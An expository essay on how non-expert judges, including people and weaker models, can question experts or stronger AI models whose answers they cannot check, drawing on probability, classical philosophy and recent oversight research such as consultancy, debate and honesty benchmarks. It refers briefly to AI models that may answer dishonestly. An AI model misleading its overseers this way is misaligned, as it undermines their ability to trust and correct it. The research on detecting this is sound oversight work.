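# How Non-Expert Judges Can Question Answers They Cannot Check

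## What a judge can learn by asking questions

People often have to accept or reject an answer they cannot check. For example, a juror hears an engineer explain why a bridge fell, or someone with a tenancy dispute asks a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude for legal advice. The person deciding knows far less than the source and usually has no time to learn the subject, but they can ask questions. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how much questioning helps. AI researchers now debate this too, because people and weaker models increasingly have to judge the work of stronger models. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what grounds a user can have for accepting a model's claim when the user could not have written the argument for it.

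A surgeon recommends removing a patient's gallbladder, and the patient must say yes or no without being able to read the scan. She is the judge, the person or model that must accept or reject an answer without being able to check it directly. The surgeon is the answerer, the person or model that gives the answer and replies to the judge's questions. A questioning policy is a rule for choosing the next question from the dialogue so far and for deciding when to stop. Most patients follow a simple policy of asking whatever comes to mind and stopping when the appointment ends.

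### Three kinds of answerer

The surgeon may be honest and right. He may be honest but mistaken, perhaps because he trusted a colleague who misread the scan. Or he may be dishonest, doubting that the patient needs the operation but recommending it because the clinic needs the fee. The patient may hear the same sentence in all three cases.

Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, explains where such a sentence can go wrong. A listener who relies on a statement makes two inferences, first from the words to what the speaker believes, and then from that belief to the facts. The first inference can fail because the speaker is ambiguous or insincere, and the second because the speaker's memory or perception is faulty. Temple Law's *Hearsay* treats each of these four failings as a separate ground on which a lawyer can attack a statement. The first inference fails with the dishonest surgeon and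 the second with the mistaken one, so a question that tests only one inference won't detect both problems.

Research on AI systems makes the same distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs, and its accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who is honest but wrong because he faithfully reports the linesmen's mistaken offside call. *Did you lie?* (2026) defines a lie, for a model acting as judge, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false when making it. By that definition, a sincere error is not a lie, but a true statement can be one if the speaker believes it is false.

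A dishonest answerer doesn't have to know the truth. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) is a mathematical model of a judge who must tell an expert from a quack, where the quack has a garbled version of the expert's information. A quack might therefore recommend the right operation by luck. This fourth combination, a dishonest answerer with a correct answer, matters less to a judge who mainly wants the right answer, and the other three are enough for most purposes.

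The patient does not know which kind of surgeon she has, and each kind calls for different questions. If the surgeon is right, she needs questions that a right surgeon can answer well; quizzing him on an obscure statistic may only make a good recommendation look bad. If he is honest but mistaken, he will try to help her by telling her who read the scan, how sure he is and what would change his mind, but testing his sincerity will not reveal his mistake. If he is dishonest, he will choose each reply for its effect, and when she asks for his reasons he will give whichever sound best. She then needs questions to which a false reply is hard to invent or easy to check elsewhere.

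### Clarifying and probing questions

A clarifying question is about what the answerer meant or what information is missing, while the reply to a probing question is evidence about whether the answer is true. People easily confuse the two because asking either one feels diligent.

AHRQ's *The 10 Questions You Should Know*, a list that a US government health agency offers to patients, contains mostly clarifying questions, such as "What is the test for?" and "How do you spell the name of that drug?" These are good questions, but a patient could ask them all and be no closer to knowing whether she needs surgery. "How many times have you done this procedure?" looks more like a probe, but the reply helps only a patient who knows what counts as a lot or a little. *Personal Health Navigator*, an advice column from Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital, gives benchmarks: for common operations such as gallbladder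 removal, fewer than ten in the past year is infrequent and more than fifty is a reasonable volume, while for a rare operation twenty could be a lot. The number helps a patient judge whether this surgeon can do the operation well, but it is much weaker evidence on whether she needs it.

In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a judge questions a model about a fixed claim for a limited number of rounds. The rules distinguish clarifying questions from checks. A clarifying question uses up a round, but the reply adds no evidence for the claim. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model replies. Clarifying questions are still useful because they help the judge work out what to check, as when a patient has to learn what a bile duct is before she can ask whether hers is blocked.

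### Diagnostic value

Some probing questions are much better than others, and probability theory can be used to measure the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient initially thinks the recommendation has a 50% chance of being correct. She asks a question that surgeons pass 80% of the time when their recommendation is correct and 30% of the time when it is not. Among 200 surgeons, half with correct recommendations, 110 would pass, and 80 of those would have correct recommendations. A pass therefore raises the probability that the recommendation is correct to 80/110, or about 73%. Of the 90 who would fail, 20 would have correct recommendations, so a failure lowers the probability to 20/90, or about 22%.

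Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in one line. In the odds form that Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, set out, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a reply is the probability that a true answerer gives it divided by the probability that a false one does. A pass here has a ratio of 0.80/0.30, about 2.67, so it turns even odds into 2.67 to 1. A failure has a ratio of 0.20/0.70, about 0.29. The diagnostic value of a question is how differently true and false answerers reply to it, as measured by this ratio. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) distinguishes the usefulness of a particular reply from that of the question, which is an average over all the replies it might bring. One such average is the expected information gain, which is the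 average reduction in the judge's uncertainty, in bits.

A diagnostic reply can still leave the answer improbable, as Crupi and colleagues point out, because the starting odds also matter. If the patient had started at 10% confidence, the same pass would have raised it only to about 23%. A reply can also be strong evidence even if people whose answers are right seldom give it, as long as people whose answers are wrong give it far less often. If one in ten surgeons who are right volunteers some awkward detail about the case, and only one in a hundred who are wrong does, hearing it multiplies the patient's odds that the surgeon is right by ten.

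When answerers who are right and answerers who are wrong pass a question equally often, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing. "Have you ruled out every other explanation for my pain?" sounds like a hard question, but if 95% of surgeons say yes whether or not they are right, a patient who was 50% confident that the surgeon was right should still be 50% confident after hearing the answer. Heuer (1999) warned CIA analysts about this problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses the example of a fever, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. Much of the evidence that people gather for a favourite hypothesis fits the rival hypotheses just as well.

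The ratio, and so the value of a question, also depends on whether false answers come from dishonest experts or mistaken ones. Suppose right and mistaken surgeons both pass a question 90% of the time, and dishonest ones pass 30% of the time. If every false recommendation comes from a dishonest surgeon, a pass has a ratio of 3 and raises the patient's confidence in the recommendation from 50% to 75%. If half come from mistaken surgeons, 60% of the surgeons giving false recommendations pass, so the ratio drops to 1.5 and her confidence rises only to 60%. If all come from mistaken surgeons, her confidence stays at 50%.

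### False acceptance and true acceptance

The patient eventually has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of false answers they accept, and their true acceptance rate is the share of true answers they accept. A good questioning policy keeps the first low and the second high. It is easy to do one without the other, as the simplest policies do. The figures below are based on the earlier question, with pass rates of 80% and 30%. They assume that the patient has several equally good questions, whose results are independent once the truth of the recommendation is fixed.

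| Policy | True acceptance | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% |
| Accept after one pass | 80% | 30% |
| Accept after two passes out of two | 64% | 9% |
| Accept after three passes out of three | 51% | 3% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% |

A patient who demands three passes is hard to fool, but she also turns down about half of the operations she needs. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for people checking a model's claims. Each further check makes them less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, since the model may reply badly or the person may misread a good reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a target for each error rate and certify a review only if it meets both. The table is also generous in treating the passes as independent. A surgeon who has bluffed his way past one question will probably bluff his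 way past a similar one, so the second pass is weaker evidence than the first.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that the judge gets right, can hide the problem. If 90% of surgeons' recommendations are true, a patient who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, while one who asks a single question and follows the result is right only 79% of the time. But asking also reduces the share of false recommendations the patient accepts from all of them to less than a third. Which policy is better depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed one, and overall accuracy doesn't account for that.

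### Consultancy and debate

Research on judges and AI experts repeatedly uses a set-up called consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and a judge questions that expert before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested an open version, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. The results appear with the experiments on human judges.

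In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge can question both experts between their speeches.

### Types of probing question

Six types of question account for much of what judges try. They differ in which answerers they can catch.

- A local check is a question about one small part of an answer, whose reply the judge can verify. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser asks whether one speaker, Lee, can attend both of two sessions. If the records put the first at 10:00 to 10:30 and the second at 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false, and it makes no difference whether the model lied or blundered. Passing is weaker evidence. With 50 requirements, one of them broken, a check on a requirement drawn at random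 exposes the conflict 2% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of barely 1.02. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instructs a questioning model to go for the single most suspicious part of an argument instead, which makes better use of each question if the questioner's suspicions are any good.

- The judge already knows the answer to a seed question and asks it to test the answerer. The patient might ask about a drug interaction that her pharmacist has explained to her. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions* describes the formal version, in which an analyst scores experts on quantities that the analyst knows and the experts should not. Seed questions measure competence. A competent surgeon with a financial motive will answer them correctly and still mislead her about the operation.

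- A consistency question comes round again in other words, or goes to a separate copy of a model or to a second witness, to see whether the replies agree. In a very old story, the young Daniel separates two men who accuse a woman of adultery and asks each of them under which tree they saw her. One names a mastic and the other an oak. The examining models in *LM vs LM* (2023) do something similar to a single model, rephrasing their questions and breaking its claim into smaller ones. A surgeon who sincerely misread the scan can pass, because he will give the same wrong answer twice.

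- An unanticipated question is one that the answerer is unlikely to have prepared for. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, quote one from research on pairs of people who said that they had eaten lunch together: where did you and your friend sit in relation to the front door? The reasoning, as *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains it, is that a truthful person can recall the answer while a liar has to make one up on the spot. It gives the judge no obvious hold on someone who remembers wrongly and believes the memory.

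- With a counter-case question the judge requests the strongest evidence against the answerer's own answer. The patient could ask, "What is the best argument for leaving my gallbladder alone?" *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) recommends questions in this spirit to any non-specialist, including what would change the expert's number and how it is most likely to be wrong, and counts "I don't know" as a substantive reply. This is the natural question for an honest surgeon who may be mistaken, since he has no wish to hide the weak points. A dishonest one can offer a feeble objection and knock it down.

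- A direct honesty question is a question or accusation about honesty itself, such as "Did you lie?" or, to the surgeon, "Would you recommend this if the clinic made no money from it?" The mistaken surgeon can truthfully say yes to the second. The dishonest surgeon can say yes too, and it costs him nothing, so the question has diagnostic value only if something in the way he replies differs from the way an honest surgeon does.

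## Whether an outsider can test an expert

A patient who questions her surgeon assumes that a person who knows no medicine can tell from the answers whether to believe someone who claims to know it. Plato gave an argument against this assumption in the *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Near the start, Socrates pretends to have a cure for headaches, a leaf that works only with a charm. Young Charmides, who has been waking with a heavy head, believes him and offers to write the charm down.

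### Plato's argument

Charmides' guardian, Critias, later proposes that temperance, the virtue they are discussing, is a knowledge of knowledge itself. Whoever has it can tell what he does and does not know, and can tell the same about other people. A judge would very much like to have this skill, since it would let her recognise expertise without sharing it. Socrates replies that it could not even tell a doctor from a pretender. In the translation by Tsouna (2022), in *Charmides, or On Temperance*, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

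1. People know about health through medicine and about harmony through music, not through a general knowledge of knowledge.
2. Someone who has only the general knowledge can therefore tell that a man knows something, but not what he knows.
3. To find out whether the man is a doctor, one must examine him on health and disease, because that is what medicine is about.
4. Examining him on these means finding out whether what he says is true and whether what he does is correct.
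5. Nobody can find out either without knowing medicine.
6. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender.

The weak steps are the fourth and fifth. The fourth assumes that the only way to examine the man is to compare each of his statements or treatments with the medical facts. But an examiner could also compare his statements with each other, or wait and see whether his patients recover. The fifth overlooks the truths about health that everyone knows. The argument shows only that an outsider cannot verify an expert's specialised claims one by one, which is narrower than its conclusion. Socrates himself qualifies the conclusion slightly when he suggests that a person with this general knowledge might test others more reliably on subjects he has also learnt.

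Socrates constantly examines people on subjects he says he does not understand, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. Earlier in the same dialogue, Charmides defines temperance as a sense of shame. Socrates gets him to agree that temperance is always good, and then that Homer was right to call shame a poor companion for a man in need. So shame is sometimes not good, and the definition fails. Socrates did not need a theory of temperance to show this, because Charmides had accepted every premise.

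In *Experts in Politics*, Lane (2024) sees this method as a systematic way for non-experts to discredit frauds. If someone cannot keep defending an account once it is shown to contradict other things she accepts, she is probably not an expert. This is not certain, because a contradiction proves that at least one of her statements is false without showing which. Charmides, for example, could have kept his definition and rejected what Homer said.

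### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, explains how an ignorant examiner can succeed. He describes a kind of argument, which he calls examination, whose target is the ignorant person who pretends to know. It starts from points that the answerer accepts and that anyone with the knowledge would have to know. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who knows a subject also knows certain things that follow from it.
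2. An outsider can know some of these consequences without knowing the subject itself.
3. So if a man gets one of them wrong, the outsider can conclude that he does not know the subject.

The outsider can also use what Aristotle calls common principles, which hold in every subject, such as the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Aristotle thinks that everyone, including amateurs, already tests self-proclaimed experts in this rough way, and that a trained questioner does it more skillfully. Scholars dispute whether Aristotle was recording Socrates' own practice. Rapp and Hasper (2013), in *Fallacious Arguments in Ancient Philosophy*, introduce Robert Bolton, who thinks he was, and Louis-André Dorion, who strongly disagrees.

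Aristotle's argument shows that an outsider can sometimes expose a pretender, but not that she can certify an expert. Suppose a patient happens to know that people can live without a gallbladder. A supposed surgeon who denies it is a fraud, but one who confirms it may know little else about medicine. If, hypothetically, every real surgeon and half of all pretenders would answer correctly, a wrong answer would prove that someone is a pretender, while a right answer would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favor of their being a surgeon. Plato was therefore wrong that an outsider can never tell the two apart, though he was closer to the truth about certifying real doctors.

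Aristotle's examination, like a seed question, tests only competence. It can catch a quack, but not a competent surgeon who has misread one scan or is lying to earn a fee.

An examiner can also make the opposite mistake of refuting someone who does know. Aristotle says this happens regularly to scientists who are not good at drawing distinctions. To adapt one of his examples, a questioner gets a geometer to agree that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles and that a triangle is a figure, then claims that the geometer has conceded this about figures in general. The geometer looks refuted even though he is right about triangles. Questioners can also hurry an answerer, tire him with long chains of questions or make him angry, and Aristotle observes that people often fail to recognise what they know when it comes up in an unfamiliar context. He distinguishes such tricks from genuine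 examination, which reveals ignorance of the subject itself. If someone used Zeno's paradoxes, which purport to show that motion is impossible, to deny that a walk after dinner is good for you, that would not be a medical argument, even if the doctor could not easily answer it. But a listener who knows no medicine may not recognise this.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle rejects the view that only doctors should judge doctors. He divides those who know medicine into ordinary practitioners, masters, and people with a general education in it, and he thinks the third group can judge too. Lane compares this group to a gymnastics judge who never reached the level of the gymnasts. This is a reasonable answer to Plato, but it helps only a judge who has had some training.

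### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman takes up Plato's question for people who have had none. In the problem that Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets out, a novice hears two supposed experts disagree. She has no opinion of her own in their field that she would trust, and she cannot become an expert before she has to decide. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks that she can sometimes have good reasons for believing one expert over the other, and he lists five places to look for them:

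- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including the credentials they have earned;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

The experts' arguments can help an outsider in two ways. The first is direct justification, which she has if she has good reason to believe an argument's premises and to think that they support its conclusion. This is rare, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. A patient who is told that her scan shows a thickened gallbladder wall cannot confirm it or tell how strongly it favours surgery.

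Indirect justification comes from how the argument goes. Suppose two surgeons disagree in front of a patient about whether to operate. Whenever the surgeon who opposes the operation presents evidence, the one who favors it offers a rebuttal, but the opposing surgeon never rebuts anything in return. The patient cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can ask what would explain the pattern. One good explanation is that the surgeon with the rebuttals has more information or better methods, so she infers that he is more likely to be right. She may therefore have good reason to think his reasons are good without knowing whether his premises are true.

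Both inferences can fail. The surgeon may have done well because he is a practised debater, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an especially unreliable sign of expertise, since coaching can produce them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts. The step from expertise to truth assumes that the expert is sincere, and if the surgeon is dishonest, his expertise makes his false answer harder to attack.

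The argument from performance also depends on comparing the expert with a rival. In consultancy there is no rival, so the judge has to think of the objections herself, which she is poorly equipped to do.

### Evidence from outside the argument

The other four kinds of evidence don't depend on the judge's ability to follow the argument, but they have problems of their own. Agreement among experts is worth less than it looks if they copy each other. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. In general, once the novice knows that one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies her odds by

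P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surgeon's recommendation has raised a patient's confidence in it to 75%. If a colleague reads only the surgeon's report and would endorse the recommendation 95% of the time whether or not it was right, his endorsement leaves her confidence at 75%. If he examines the scan himself and would agree with 90% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones, his agreement raises it to 90%. The patient can ask him whether he examined the scan, even though she can't evaluate it herself.

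As an example of evidence about experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Unless the companies were funding research on much better drugs, a reader learns little from one more company-sponsored study without an unfavourable conclusion. A novice can often get this sort of evidence easily, but it doesn't help when both experts have something to gain or when a whole field shares a bias.

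Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. He points out that a novice can get around Plato's problem, the apparent need to know the right answers already, when a claim that is esoteric at one time becomes obvious at another. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it now works. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others. A juror, however, can't look up a witness's record, and a patient who must decide today can't wait for the outcome of her own case. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

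### Talking like an expert

An old objection to judging experts by how they argue is that some people argue well about things they don't understand. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* discusses an example from Plato's *Gorgias*, in which the orator Gorgias boasts that rhetoric makes him more persuasive than people who know the subject. Socrates points out that this is true only when the audience is ignorant of the subject, as a non-expert judge is.

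This objection applies to Goldman's idea of winning an exchange. The novice cannot assess the rebuttals, so she can only count the replies that sound like rebuttals, and a confident bluffer can produce one every time. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Lane discusses, therefore advises laypeople to check credentials and warning signs such as conflicts of interest, and not to try to judge the arguments themselves.

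The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) say that people acquire interactional expertise through conversation, without full practical immersion. They test for it with an imitation game, in which a judge asks open-ended questions of a practitioner and someone who can only talk about the field, without being told which is which. Judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, according to the researchers' own account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The colour-blind people had spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour.

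In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes taking such a test himself. He is a sociologist who began interviewing gravitational wave physicists in 1972. A Cardiff professor set eight technical questions, and Collins answered them alongside gravitational wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. His marks compared well with the gravitational wave physicists' and were markedly better than the other two groups'.

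So good answers do not prove that the person giving them can do the work. But Collins earned his marks by knowing a great deal about the field, and he would have been a reasonable person for a judge to ask about gravitational waves. His fluency also took decades to acquire, and few frauds would spend that long. A novice is in greater danger from someone who knows far less than Collins and would fail a physicist's questions but can pass the novice's.

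Collins also marked the answers in the same experiment, and his marks were much closer to the gravitational wave physicists' than the other groups' were. He was an outsider who had learnt to judge experts without becoming one, as Aristotle said was possible, although it had taken him most of his career.

### Contradiction and evasion

Mathematicians have proved that a weak questioner can reliably check a much stronger answerer in the special case of interactive proofs. In ordinary questioning, how much a contradiction reveals depends on how often people with true answers also contradict themselves. A truthful witness may muddle the order of events, while a liar who has rehearsed may tell the same story every time.

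Evasion is harder still to interpret. Aristotle thought that scientists lose arguments because they fail to draw distinctions, so an expert who avoids the traps he described will often say that the answer depends on what the questioner means. To a patient or a juror, that can sound like a dodge. Some evidence links an expert's style of thinking to accuracy. Lane describes a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political pundits who drew on many ideas made better predictions than those who clung to one big idea, and were less defensive about their mistakes. She thinks that laypeople can learn to recognise the difference. But Tetlock compared predictions with what later happened. He didn't test whether a layperson can spot a defensive expert in a short conversation. Researchers can test that more directly in mock trials and interviews with liars, by counting how often people with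 true answers and people with false ones contradict themselves or dodge a question, and checking whether the questioner can tell.

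## Choosing questions for a cooperative answerer

A cooperative answerer replies sincerely but may be mistaken. If a surgeon is cooperative, his patient only has to estimate how often surgeons who are right and surgeons who are mistaken would give each possible reply to a question. She can then use those rates to calculate which question to ask.

Suppose she is choosing between two questions, and we invent numbers for how surgeons answer each. The first is "Did you read the scan yourself?" As in the earlier examples, the pass rates are 80% and 30%: 80% of surgeons who are right say yes, and 30% of mistaken ones do, because many of them relied on a colleague's misreading. The second is "Are you confident in the diagnosis?", and 95% of surgeons who are right and 90% of mistaken ones say yes.

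### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is, in bits. For a claim that has a probability p of being true, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at certainty. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each reply weighted by its probability:

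expected information gain = H(before) − Σ P(reply) × H(after that reply)

The patient starts with 50% confidence in the recommendation, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If she asks the scan question, she has a 55% chance of hearing yes, which would raise her confidence to 73% and leave 0.85 bits. A no would lower it to 22% and leave 0.76 bits. The weighted average is 0.81 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.19 bits. If she asks the confidence question instead, a yes would raise her from 50% to only 51%. A no would lower her to 33%, but she has only a 7.5% chance of hearing it. The expected gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly a thirtieth of the gain from the scan question.

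In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) credit this measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley and use an equivalent formula that makes bad questions easier to spot. The gain is the questioner's uncertainty about the reply, minus the uncertainty about the reply that would remain if she already knew the truth. Their example is a game of guessing a celebrity. Asking "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" gains only 0.01 bits, because the reply is almost as hard to predict when the questioner knows who the celebrity is (an entropy of 0.88 bits) as when she doesn't (0.89 bits). Asking "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because knowing the name reduces the entropy of the reply from 0.97 bits to 0.17. A judge who chooses questions only because she can't predict the replies will therefore waste many of them.

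### Twenty Questions

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ N bits. When replies are always clear and correct, the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half, which gains a full bit of information. With sixteen animals left, a question that fits eight of them reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3. "Is it a penguin?" has an expected gain of only 0.34 bits, because fifteen times out of sixteen it rules out a single animal. Four questions that each halve the possibilities can identify one animal out of sixteen, and twenty can identify one out of just over a million.

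Halving is fragile if the answerer makes mistakes. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tests six recent models on a version with no room for error. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has exactly log₂ N questions to find the chosen one. A second copy of the same model sees only the chosen paragraph and replies yes or no. If it replies wrongly, the questioner unknowingly rules out the right paragraph. The results of the five best models fit a simple rule in which each round succeeds about 93% of the time. At that rate, a model would win slightly less than half of the games with 1,024 paragraphs, which take ten rounds.

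The sixth model, Claude Opus 5, won 28 of its 68 games, and wrong replies caused most of its losses. Potash inspected 34 of its clearest errors and found that in 32 the model had answered no to a question about something in the paragraph's first sentence. The game doesn't reward deception, so these errors illustrate how an honest but mistaken answerer can defeat a sensible questioning policy.

A questioner can guard against mistakes by treating each reply as evidence, not proof. In the board game Battleship, the method of Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, responds to a no by lowering the probability of every ship layout that would make the answer yes, but not to zero, so a later reply can raise it again. If one reply in ten is wrong, even a question that splits the probability exactly in half provides at most 0.53 bits, so the questioner needs about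 twice as many questions as it would if every reply were correct.

### Greedy choice and planning ahead

A greedy questioner asks the question with the highest expected gain now, then recalculates after each reply. This can go badly when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose a clinic has two scans on file, A and B. One belongs to the patient, and only one shows gallstones. Asking only "Which scan shows the stones?" or only "Which scan is mine?" would tell her nothing about whether she has gallstones, but asking both would give her the answer. A greedy questioner would score each question at zero and might never ask either, while one who planned two questions ahead would see that the pair is worth a full bit.

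Planning far ahead quickly becomes impractical, though. With ten candidate questions at each step and two possible replies to each, looking five questions ahead means considering 3.2 million sequences. Grand and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the best long plan. They look one step ahead, which they describe as simple and effective in practice. A human judge will rarely do better, but she can watch for pairs of questions like the ones about the scans.

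### The value of information

Expected information gain treats all uncertainty as equally worth removing. A patient deciding about an operation has a narrower interest, since a reply helps her only if it might change what she does. The value of information measures this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it as follows:

value of information = Σ P(reply) × (expected value of the best action after that reply) − (expected value of the best action now)

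The judge subtracts the cost of asking each question from its value and picks the question with the highest remaining value. She stops when no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the patient is already 90% confident in the recommendation and thinks that an unnecessary operation and a missed one would be equally bad. The scan question still has an expected gain of 0.07 bits. But a yes would raise her confidence to 96% and a no would lower it to 72%, so she would have the operation in either case and the question is worth nothing to her. This is why, in the first section, the patient who accepted every recommendation was right more often than the one who followed the reply to a single question. The second patient rejected the recommendation whenever the reply was no, even when a no was too weak to justify that.

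If she thinks an unnecessary operation would be four times as bad as a missed one, the same question becomes worth asking. She should now go ahead only if she is more than 80% confident, so an answer of "no" would stop her. If a missed operation counts as one unit of harm, asking the question reduces her expected harm from 0.40 to 0.30. The information gain is 0.07 bits in both cases.

Greedy choice can mislead here too. The patient who thinks both errors equally bad might have a second, independent question with the same pass rates. Neither question alone could change her decision, so a greedy patient, who looks only one question ahead, would ask neither. But two failures would lower her confidence to 42%, and she would refuse the operation. Asking both questions therefore raises her chance of deciding correctly from 90% to 91.3%.

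Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two measures by giving language models ambiguous questions and letting them either answer or ask a simulated user what was meant. One version chose clarifying questions by their value and another by information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, the two versions were about equally accurate. But the version based on information gain, and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based version. The extra questions reduced the models' uncertainty about the user but did little to improve the answer.

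The calculation also accounts for what happens after a mistake. In a second version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer. A small model that chose by value then asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections was lower than that of the other methods. Asking fewer questions makes sense for a request about restaurants, where the user can fix an error with one more message, but it makes less sense for a decision about removing a gallbladder, where an error is harder to correct.

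Dong and colleagues varied the stakes instead. Their models played Twenty Questions with animals and with diagnoses drawn from real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct guess was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. Many systems keep asking until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, but the right threshold depends on the stakes and on the penalty for asking a question. Across these games and two other tasks, choosing by value matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and it required no threshold tuning.

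### Learning which clarifying questions help

Before large language models, researchers had to learn the value of a question from records of what people asked. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each with a clarifying question from another user and the poster's response. In their example, someone needs help with settings on the operating system Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. The make of the person's wifi card probably doesn't matter, and asking whether they run one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because a "no" would rule out very little.

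For each post, the system gathered ten candidate questions from similar posts. It estimated how likely each possible reply was and how useful the post would be with that reply added, then ranked the questions by expected usefulness. The system learned what counts as useful from the questions people had asked, not from whether anyone later solved the problem.

Rao and Daumé tested the system on 500 posts, with two experts choosing the best question for each. The system's top choice matched at least one expert's choice 27.7% of the time, against 17.5% for random choice and 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but did not calculate expected usefulness. The experts agreed with each other on the best question only slightly more often than chance. When the candidates excluded the question a user had originally asked, the system's lead over the other neural networks was no longer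 statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a computer can learn from people's questions than that calculating expected usefulness improved its choices.

*CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to simulate a user's reply to each candidate question. Several models then answer the original request with that reply added, and the system groups their answers by meaning. It selects the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. This fails when the models share a misconception, because their answers agree and the system detects no uncertainty. Other researchers use information gain as a training reward, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026).

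### How well language models choose questions

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems with exactly one missing fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must realize it needs to ask how many she started with. The model picks its question from a list, so each choice can be marked right or wrong.

The models did well on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, chose correctly on 91% of the word problems. But no model got above 50% on logic puzzles or on planning problems about stacking blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic puzzle but picked the right question for only 37% of the incomplete ones, so the difficulty was not just in solving the puzzles. An ordinary search program that tried the possibilities systematically got 99.8%.

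Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems with several missing facts and used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models solved the extended school mathematics problems so reliably that the researchers had to write harder ones. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. With two facts missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

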